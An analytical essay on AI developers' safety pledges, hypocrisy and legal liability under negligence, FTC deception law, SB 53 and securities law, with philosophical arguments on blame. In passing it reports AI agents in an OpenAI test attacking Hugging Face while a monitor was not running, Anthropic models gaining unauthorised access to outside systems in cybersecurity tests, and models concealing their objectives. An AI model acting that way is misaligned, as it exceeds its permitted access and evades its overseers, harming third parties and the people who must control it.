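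How far such a duty reaches depends largely on who relied on the protection. A railroad posted a watchman at a level crossing, though no law required it. One day he was absent, and a train hit a truck. A federal appeals court held in 1930 that the railroad had failed in its duty to a passenger in the truck who knew about the watchman and had relied on him. The court said his absence would probably not have been negligent toward a traveller who had never heard of him, unless the crossing was dangerous enough to need a watchman anyway.

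The farmer who has never heard of either developer is like that traveller. He can sue over careless conduct, but not over the loss of a protection he never relied on. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from 1965, makes a partial exception by extending the duty to people who get hurt because somebody else relied on the undertaking. If a senator drops a bill because a developer has undertaken to test its models thoroughly, and the farmer is injured as a result, his lawyer could try this argument. It isn't clear that a court would accept it, partly because the *Restatement* leaves open whether a promise counts as an undertaking when no work has begun.

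### When the false statement is the offence

In the cases so far, someone has suffered harm, and the company's statements help determine who is responsible. Under deception law, a misleading statement can itself be the offence. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has used this law against companies that broke their privacy promises. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of sharing users' information without their permission after promising not to. There was no general federal privacy law, so a rival that had made no such promise could have shared much the same information without breaking deception law.

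Under the Commission's 1983 test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A developer that says "We test every model for eight weeks" but tests for three could be making a deceptive claim. Saying "Nobody tests like we do" probably couldn't count as deceptive, since it is only puffery.

The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. An insincere developer is therefore in the same legal position as one whose website is wrong because two departments failed to talk to each other, although the insincere one is much more to blame. Penalties don't closely match guilt either. In 2011 the Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. That led only to a settlement and an order governing the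 company's future conduct. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019, after the Commission accused it of breaking that order.

The Commission can also act against the indifferent developer if its practices are *unfair*, meaning that they cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. But proving unfairness requires weighing the harm against the benefits, while the Commission can prove deception by comparing what the company claimed with what it did.

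### California's SB 53

California has made it illegal for large AI developers to break their own safety rules. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if they earn more than $500 million a year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

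An indifferent developer of that size must therefore now promise something, but it still decides how much. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the revising developer complies with SB 53, while the yielding developer violates it by breaking a rule it has left in place.

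SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. This exemption makes SB 53 closer to ordinary moral judgment than federal deception law is, though a reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the law would still make companies reluctant to talk about catastrophic risk.

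The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 barely a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that a model at that level needed special safeguards in case the model itself misbehaved, such as by deceiving people or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before releasing it.

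OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, although OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the rule didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

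The critics' case was unusually easy to make because they could point to a rule that OpenAI had written. They didn't have to show that the model was dangerous or what a careful company would have done. But the argument still depended on what the rule meant. If OpenAI had always read the rule as allowing what it did, it did nothing wrong. If it honestly misread the rule, it may have broken the law without being much to blame. If it looked for a convenient reading only after noticing that the safeguards weren't ready, it was making excuses. Outsiders would need internal emails to tell which of these happened, and those are harder to get than a published framework.

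The allegation seems to have had no result so far. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and in September Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed".

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the highest danger level, and it mostly covers released models, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. Anthropic also lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy on its Transparency Hub. A company with two frameworks may be able to break the stricter one without breaking SB 53, as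 long as it doesn't mislead anyone about it.

SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had not supported the bill until the governor signed it, asked for an amendment to cover models still in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the legislative session had only days left and that it was unclear whether the amendment could pass in time. Even if it passed, it probably would not apply to the July attack.

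In mid-November, California sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the attorney general's office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News reports in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta had said in September that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

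The deception charge depends on what OpenAI told people, but California could have brought the public nuisance charge against a company that had never mentioned safety. Public nuisance roughly means unreasonably interfering with something everyone has a right to, such as public safety. OpenAI's past statements may still help prove that charge. The company had stressed the importance of monitoring AI systems used internally, and it has acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems did not run on the tests that led to the attack. It would struggle to argue that nobody could have known monitoring mattered. These are still allegations, and the case is at an early stage.

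### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus for investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect. They don't have to show that the company meant to mislead them. For most other statements to investors, such as those made in interviews, they have to prove fraud, which requires intent or at least recklessness.

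Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. The statement took effect on 18 November, when the company priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Nearly a third of the 335 pages filed in October are about risks. Long lists of risks are customary, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but Anthropic's risk section has about four and a half times as many words as the one in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

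Some of the disclosures are frank. Besides the warning about existential risk, Anthropic admits that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than it can develop safety measures. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the models have got better at concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they are behaving as intended. The company also warns that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own.

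The same warnings can help Anthropic against one plaintiff and hurt it against another. An investor who read that the models might outpace the safety measures will find it hard to claim they were misled if that happens. But someone injured by a model, who may never have seen the warning, can use it as evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

A warning can itself be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook partly because the company had warned that people *could* misuse its users' data when, the investors alleged, it knew that Cambridge Analytica already had. By reporting the four incidents, Anthropic has reduced its risk of a similar suit.

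Anthropic promised investors much less about safety than its reputation might suggest. The company states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must "balance" its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. That isn't a promise to put safety first. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board, while the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters put to stockholders.

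Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year, which leaves ordinary investors with little recourse. Others, including the trustees, the founders and the company itself, can also sue. Sharma also notes that the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway.

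The MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors. To win a suit on that basis, an investor would need to point to a specific false statement, and "we balance several interests" is very hard to prove false. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. If he is right about its willingness to pay, an investor might one day complain that Anthropic cared more about safety than it had disclosed.

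### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI has made safety commitments to parties much better placed to enforce them. It began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to turn its nonprofit-controlled business into a public benefit corporation in return for 20 concessions. California's attorney general said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized".

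According to Not For Private Gain, the most important concession is that directors deciding on safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and must ignore the stockholders' financial interests. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice and that nobody resisted.

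The coalition doubts that this oversight is working. It found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and after ten months it hadn't done so. Another concern is the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test under way, but advised that they didn't need to stop it. That advice might breach the agreements if they were thinking of the cost of a delay, but probably wouldn't if they just misjudged the danger, though it could still have been careless. The coalition doesn't know whether anyone told the committee.

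These agreements avoid the main defect of a pledge to the public, because each was made to a specific party that can insist on it or change its terms. They also show how professing a purpose can create a legal duty that an indifferent company would never have had. The states could bargain for concessions because OpenAI's founders had presented it as a charity for humanity's benefit. A developer founded only to make money could have reorganised without asking them.

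Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Sam Altman for $150 billion, arguing that they had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission for commercial gain. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge then dismissed the case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

The verdict was therefore about timing. It didn't establish whether OpenAI had followed its mission or betrayed it, so it doesn't vindicate the company. Time limits make sense regardless of who was in the right, because people forget events and lose documents. The limit often starts to run when the person suing knew about the wrong or should have known. This may help a company that abandons a pledge openly, since nobody can claim years later to have only just found out.

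The trial did make OpenAI's conduct easier to judge, because Kolter gave his testimony about the delayed releases there.

### How closely liability follows blame

| Law | What makes a developer liable | Must it have known or meant it? | Does it cover the indifferent developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that harms someone | No | Yes |
| Voluntary undertaking | Careless protection that people relied on, or that made the danger worse | No | Only if it offered protection |
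| Federal deception law | A misleading claim that matters to customers | No | Only if it misleads customers |
| SB 53 | Breaking its own framework, or a misleading statement about risk | No, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | Yes, if it is large enough, but it chooses its own rules |
| Securities Act | An important falsehood or misleading omission in the registration statement | No | Only if it misleads investors |

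A developer can be liable under any of these laws without knowing it was doing anything wrong. How much it knew and cared matters more in criminal cases and when a court sets the punishment, as with punitive damages. So a finding of liability is often good evidence that a developer did something it shouldn't have, but it is weak evidence of how much the developer is to blame.

The laws also differ in when they apply. Suppose both developers test a model for three weeks and release it, and the one-in-a-thousand disaster doesn't happen. Nobody can sue either developer for negligence, because nobody has been hurt. But the professing developer told its customers that it tests for eight weeks, so the Federal Trade Commission can pursue it straight away. If its framework included the eight weeks, California can too. The indifferent developer, whose framework requires very little, has broken none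 of these rules. Only the professing developer can end up with a legal record, although both took the same risk and the indifferent one may well have cared less about it.

That record isn't unfair, since the professing developer did mislead its customers, but it doesn't show how recklessly each company behaved. The size of a fine can be just as uninformative. California can demand at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, an amount Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at the revenue Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026.

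## Does harsher blame for hypocrites reward silence?

A developer that advertises eight weeks of testing but does only three can stop being a hypocrite either by testing for eight weeks or by taking down the advertisement. Taking it down is easy, but leaves the farmer facing the same risk. If critics are much harder on hypocrites than on companies that never claimed to care about safety, developers may make fewer claims without making their models any safer.

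### Live up to it or stop saying it

Hypocrites benefit from not having to choose between what they preach and what they do. Carey (2024), in *Hypocrisy and Epistemic Injustice*, describes a preacher who denounces infidelity while having an affair. To avoid hypocrisy, he would have to give up either the denunciations or the affair, and he would lose something either way. A rule against hypocrisy requires him to choose, but it may not specify which to give up.

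Brunero, in *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements*, distinguishes two readings of "practise what you preach". On the *narrow* reading, preaching a standard gives you a moral duty to meet it. On the *wide* reading, morality forbids only preaching a standard while falling short of it, so you can comply either by meeting the standard or by not preaching it.

Brunero defends the wide reading. Suppose he is writing a paper and snaps at a friend for taking a break from hers. On the narrow reading, he now has a duty not to take a break himself, just because he was grumpy. It seems more sensible to say that both may take a break and that he shouldn't have snapped. The opposite narrow rule, which forbids people to criticise what they do themselves, is no better, because it would give a member of a fascist party a moral reason not to criticise the party's crimes.

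Brunero is writing about people who criticise others, but the wide reading also suits most professions of safety. Promises are an exception, because a developer that has promised a hospital eight weeks of testing can't free itself by announcing that it no longer promises anything.

The philosopher Daniela Dover, whom Brunero quotes, doubts that criticising others for what you do yourself is a separate wrong. Her example is a governor who hires prostitutes and denounces other people for it. If hiring them is wrong, he should stop hiring them, and it would be bad advice to tell him to stop denouncing it, since "it is better to be half right than all wrong". Brunero replies that the wide rule doesn't give this advice, because it only says that combining the act with the denunciation is a further fault. He accepts that someone can remove that fault in the "wrong direction" and be worse overall.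 Heck (2009) made a similar point to a reader who asked whether hypocrites should stop advocating good principles, answering that they might stop doing wrong instead.

A yielding developer that deletes its pledge and goes on testing for three weeks has ended its hypocrisy the wrong way, because it is still endangering people. Similarly, when Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to pause, it became less likely to break its word later, but that alone did not make its models less dangerous.

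Taking down a false claim stops it from misleading customers and recruits. It also helps others judge what should be expected of them. Carey argues that when influential people pretend to meet a very demanding standard, they distort everyone else's view of what morality requires. If a leading developer falsely says it tests for eight weeks, a legislator might require eight weeks of every company, believing that one already does this. A small company that can afford only five might wrongly conclude that it is negligent.

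Deleting the pledge can change the danger, depending on what effect the pledge had. If engineers were using it to resist pressure for even shorter tests, deleting it makes the next release more dangerous. But if it mainly helped the company raise money for larger models, deleting it might slow the company down and make the public a little safer.

### The all-or-nothing problem

Blaming people for half-measures raises a puzzle that the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice your arms to save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice. Saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. Together, these judgments seem to imply that anyone who isn't going to save both ought to save neither. That can't be right, since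 a child who could have lived would die.

In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) explains that Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to give up your arms for one child, you can't use the loss of your arms as an excuse for abandoning the other. You ought to save both or, failing that, one. Only someone unwilling to make the sacrifice may do nothing.

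Pummer objects that, on Horton's view, people who care less have weaker duties. Two people might both keep their arms and let the children die, where one was willing to help but also willing not to, and the other never considered helping. On Horton's view, only the first did wrong. It would be just as odd if the professing developer had stricter duties than the indifferent one merely because it was more willing to take precautions.

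Pummer's own solution is to reject the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "save neither rather than one". He imagines one button that saves a hundred children, and a second that saves the same hundred and also another child's foot. Pressing either drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may refuse to press anything, and it seems wrong to press the first button when you could press the second. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button to let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that if you aren't going to do the best thing, you have a *conditional permission* to do the next best. Saving one child is still wrong when you could save both, but nobody should persuade you to save neither instead.

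A company that releases a dangerous model without precautions creates the danger, unlike someone who walks past a collapsing building with children inside. This weakens the defense that critics are attacking a professing developer for saving one child while its indifferent rival saves none. The puzzle arises only if building AI without precautions is permissible. It might be if the risk were tiny, or if the people exposed to it had agreed to bear it. But it is hard to believe that a company may take a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a great many people who were never asked.

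Another of Pummer's examples fits better. You ought not to murder anyone, but if you are going to murder someone, you ought to do it gently. Likewise, a developer that is going to release a risky model whatever anyone says ought at least to take some precautions. It isn't puzzling that the precautions make the release less bad without making it permissible.

A developer might be closer to Horton's rescuer if the alternative were to stay out of AI, which is surely permissible. In the earlier case, a developer lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12 to 10 percent by joining the race. If more care could have lowered it to 9 percent at hardly any extra cost, joining with less care is wrong, yet everyone is still safer than if the company had stayed out. If these figures were right, it would be perverse to tell the company to leave. But this defence depends on how the company affects the risk,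 so an indifferent developer that behaved identically could use it too.

Pledges can raise the same puzzle. A developer that promises eight weeks of testing and does six breaks its word, even if its model is better tested than that of a rival that promised nothing and did an adequate five. Unlike the rescuer, this developer could easily have done the same testing without breaking its word by promising only six weeks, unless it would never have reached six without promising eight.

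### Blame for getting involved

In *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), the blogger Jai makes a broader complaint about how people assign blame. The title is a joke about the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which observing a particle changes it. In the ethical version, which Jai rejects, anyone who observes a problem or has anything to do with it is then to blame for it, if only for not doing more. Anyone who also benefits from it is "a complete monster".

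Jai's examples describe people who helped a little and drew more anger than those who didn't help at all. In 2010 New York chose homeless applicants at random for an assistance programme and tracked some of those who missed out as a control group. The programme was already helping as many people as it could, but the Manhattan borough president accused the city of making guinea pigs of vulnerable people. In 2012 a company called BBH Labs paid 13 homeless volunteers in Austin $20 a day, plus donations, to offer wireless internet to festivalgoers. The company got scathing press that it would have avoided by ignoring homeless people. When Detroit began cutting off water to people who hadn't paid their bills, the animal-rights group PETA offered to pay the bills of families who went vegan for 30 days, and critics called PETA "the worst".

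This complaint is fair when those who got involved left nobody worse off and those who escaped blame did no better. One of Jai's readers objected that firms that profit from cheap homeless labour might lobby to keep people homeless. Jai answered that doctors profit from illness too, though he allowed that the objection might hold for private prisons. Profit alone doesn't make a good deed wrong, but it is a reason to watch people who can worsen the problem they profit from.

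AI developers have a fair complaint when critics pick apart a safety test that one company published and ignore a rival that ran none. The complaint is much weaker when the criticism is about releasing a dangerous model. PETA hadn't turned off anybody's water, whereas a company that warns about powerful AI while building it is partly responsible for the problem, and would be even if it had never warned anyone. The complaint doesn't excuse deception either, because someone who misleads people has done more than notice a problem.

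Critics also choose targets for reasons unrelated to guilt. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman published *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests that included letting outside auditors examine the company's models and publishing more about its security. Stein-Perlman considered Anthropic the best of the leading developers on safety and chose it because it was the most likely to listen. A list for any other developer, Stein-Perlman wrote, would have included most of the same requests "plus lots more". Somebody who saw only the list for Anthropic could easily have concluded that it was doing worse on safety than the others.

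### When a pledge is worth making

A simple calculation shows how blame affects the decision to make a pledge. Let *b* be what the pledge is worth to a developer in customers, recruits and goodwill. Let *f* be the chance that it falls short, *d* the chance that outsiders find out if it does, and *h* the extra penalty for hypocrisy, over and above what a silent company would suffer for the same conduct. A developer that cares only about these costs and benefits will make the pledge if

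*b* > *f* × *d* × *h*.

Suppose the pledge is worth $10 million to a developer, outsiders discover 80 percent of failures, and the extra penalty for a discovered failure is $50 million. If the developer's chance of falling short is *f*, its expected penalty is *f* × 0.8 × $50 million, or *f* × $40 million. The developer will make the pledge only if *f* is below 25 percent, because otherwise the expected penalty is at least as large as the pledge's value.

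The table shows how five developers would respond to this penalty and to a milder one of $15 million. The pledge is worth $10 million to each of them.

| Developer | Chance of falling short | Chance of discovery | Expected penalty if *h* is $50 million | Expected penalty if *h* is $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 80% | $4 million: pledges | $1.2 million: pledges |
| Ambitious | 40% | 80% | $16 million: stays silent | $4.8 million: pledges |
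| Insincere | 100% | 80% | $40 million: stays silent | $12 million: stays silent |
| Insincere and secretive | 100% | 10% | $5 million: pledges | $1.5 million: pledges |
| Vague | 2% | 80% | $0.8 million: pledges | $0.24 million: pledges |

Both the mild and the harsh penalty deter the insincere developer. The extra $35 million here only silences the ambitious developer, which would have kept its pledge 60 percent of the time. If that developer would have tested for eight weeks only 30 percent of the time without a pledge, the public gets about three fewer properly tested models in every ten. If it would have tested just as often without a pledge, the public loses only the information.

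Neither penalty deters a developer that hides its failures or one whose pledge is too vague to break. Punishment alone would deter the secretive developer only if the penalty exceeded $100 million, and at that level even a developer with a 13 percent chance of falling short would make no pledge. Inspecting the secretive developer more closely would be better. If outsiders could discover 80 percent of its failures, a $15 million penalty would be enough. Vague pledges are harder to deal with because the penalty depends on catching a breach. Customers can at least refuse to give them much credit, which lowers *b*.

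The calculation so far assumes that developers can't change how likely they are to fail. Suppose the ambitious developer could spend $5 million on better testing and reduce its chance of falling short from 40 to 10 percent. Under the harsh penalty, it would gain $10 million from the pledge, spend $5 million on testing and expect to lose $4 million in penalties. It would end up $1 million better off than if it stayed silent, so it would make the pledge and improve its testing. Under the mild penalty, better testing would save it only $3.6 million in expected penalties, so it would make the pledge without improving its testing. Harsh blame can therefore improve conduct if improvement is cheap enough. If better testing cost $7 million instead, the developer would stay silent under the same harsh penalty.

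SB 53 doesn't let large developers stay completely silent, so harsh blame may lead them to write vaguer pledges as well as fewer.

### Companies that keep quiet

Companies in other industries sometimes hide things they could boast about. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 executives by the consultancy South Pole, nearly a quarter said they didn't plan to do more than the bare minimum to publicise their net-zero emissions targets. Carlos and Lewis studied companies that kept quiet about certifications they had earned, and concluded that some did so to avoid looking hypocritical. A company that announces it has won a prize for clean production gives people a reason to look into its pollution.

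But companies also keep quiet for other reasons. Some winemakers don't label their organic wine as organic because the label can lower its price. According to a 2017 study, English tourism businesses advertised only 30 percent of what they did for the environment, apparently because they feared that customers would expect a less enjoyable stay. Other companies may not want to annoy investors who think environmental spending wastes money. So the South Pole figure doesn't measure how many companies keep quiet because of critics.

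Silence also affects other companies. Carlos and Lewis point out that good practices spread largely because companies compare themselves with each other, so hiding them reduces the pressure on everyone else. They warn activists not to stifle the practices they want to encourage. Similarly, if an AI developer quietly ran a better safety test, its rivals wouldn't know to copy it.

Anthropic shows some sign of this. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works there, told Stein-Perlman in a reply that discussing the company in public was exhausting, and that a loud minority made the online AI safety community the "most hostile and least charitable" one he spent time in. He understood why many colleagues stayed away. A commenter who works on policy worried about the incentives this created. Another reader, Adam Scholl, thought the stress came mostly from having to defend a bad plan, and that strong objections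 to the plan were good.

Both could be right. If some employees say less because critics treat honest mistakes as lies, outsiders lose useful information. If others say less because they have no good answer, the criticism may be having its intended effect. Hatfield-Dodds also gave confidentiality as a major reason for the difficulty, and confidentiality would still limit what employees can say if critics were more polite.

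### Talk that raises standards

The strongest reason to tolerate some mismatch between a company's words and actions is that talking about a goal can help the company reach it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen gave this reason in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility.

This probably happens mainly through staff, who can also turn against the company. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* is a study of a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability. Its high ambitions raised its employees' moral expectations, and when it fell short, they could see that as hypocrisy. An engineer who joined a developer because of its pledge may fight hard for longer tests, and may be angrier than anyone else if she loses.

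*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) offers an explanation of why such talk sometimes leads to improvement and sometimes doesn't. When managers keep repeating claims that mainly persuade themselves, they create tensions, and employees eventually stop engaging. Talk is more likely to lead to improvement when people can openly contest it. This paper and the one by Christensen and colleagues are mainly theoretical, so they show how talk could raise standards but not how often it does.

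If they are right, aspirational talk works partly because hypocrisy draws some blame. Engineers can't use a pledge to resist a manager who wants to shorten the tests if nobody would complain about breaking it. But if every shortfall brings the same accusation of fraud, the manager has a good argument for never publishing a target again. Critics can avoid both problems by going easier on a developer that openly reports missing a target than on one that advertises tests it never ran.

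### Hypocrisy and cruelty

In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), the political theorist Judith Shklar argued that liberals should treat cruelty, not hypocrisy, as the worst vice. She worried that people who hate hypocrisy most become too tolerant of those who are openly cruel. Like O'Brien and Whelan, she also thought some hypocrisy was inevitable in liberal democracies.

A reckless release isn't exactly cruel, since the developer doesn't want anyone to suffer, but it is easy to make the same mistake about it. Suppose a hypocritical developer takes a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing a million people, and a frank one takes a 1-in-1,000 chance. The expected deaths are 500 for the hypocritical developer and 1,000 for the frank one. Someone who prefers the frank developer because it is honest is accepting 500 more expected deaths.

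Critics who care most about preventing harm still have a reason to punish false claims about safety. As the example of the vegan job applicants showed, careful developers can't distinguish themselves if careless ones can make the same claims without penalty. Customers and legislators then can't reward care, and developers have less reason to take it. But because these critics punish false claims to prevent harm, it would be self-defeating to do it in a way that drives customers to a more dangerous company.

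This suggests that critics should blame both developers heavily for the dangerous release, and blame the one that professed safety somewhat more for its false claim. If they criticize only that developer's hypocrisy and ignore its rival, the easiest way to escape criticism is to stop professing safety. Staying silent is much less attractive when critics also blame the rival for the release.

### Deserved blame and useful blame

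We can't tell from these incentives how much blame either developer deserves. English courts take up to a third off a sentence when the defendant pleads guilty early. The discount encourages pleas that spare witnesses from testifying and free the court for other cases, but a burglar who pleads guilty stole just as much as one who goes to trial. Similarly, there may be good reasons to be lenient with a developer that publishes its failures, even though it may be no less to blame for them.

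How much blame a developer deserves for a release depends on what it did, knew and cared about at the time, while how much blame it is useful to express also depends on who is listening and what they will do next. A critic might write about Anthropic because it is likely to respond, and ignore a guiltier company because it won't. That is a sensible use of her time, as long as she doesn't say that Anthropic is guiltier. She can choose her subject and tone for their effects, but if she exaggerates the company's guilt to get a result, she misleads her readers much as she accuses the company of misleading people.

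The same distinction applies to the company's defenders. They may argue that developers will stop publishing safety policies if critics keep attacking those that do. That may be a good reason to hold back criticism, but it isn't a reason to think that the developers did nothing wrong. The argument also sounds less convincing when the developer makes it, because the developer is then using its own future silence as an argument for leniency.

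Withholding criticism also does harm, which may fall on the people with the strongest complaints. The engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of a false pledge might accept that criticising the company publicly will make other developers more cautious about what they promise, but she could still reasonably refuse to keep quiet for their sake.
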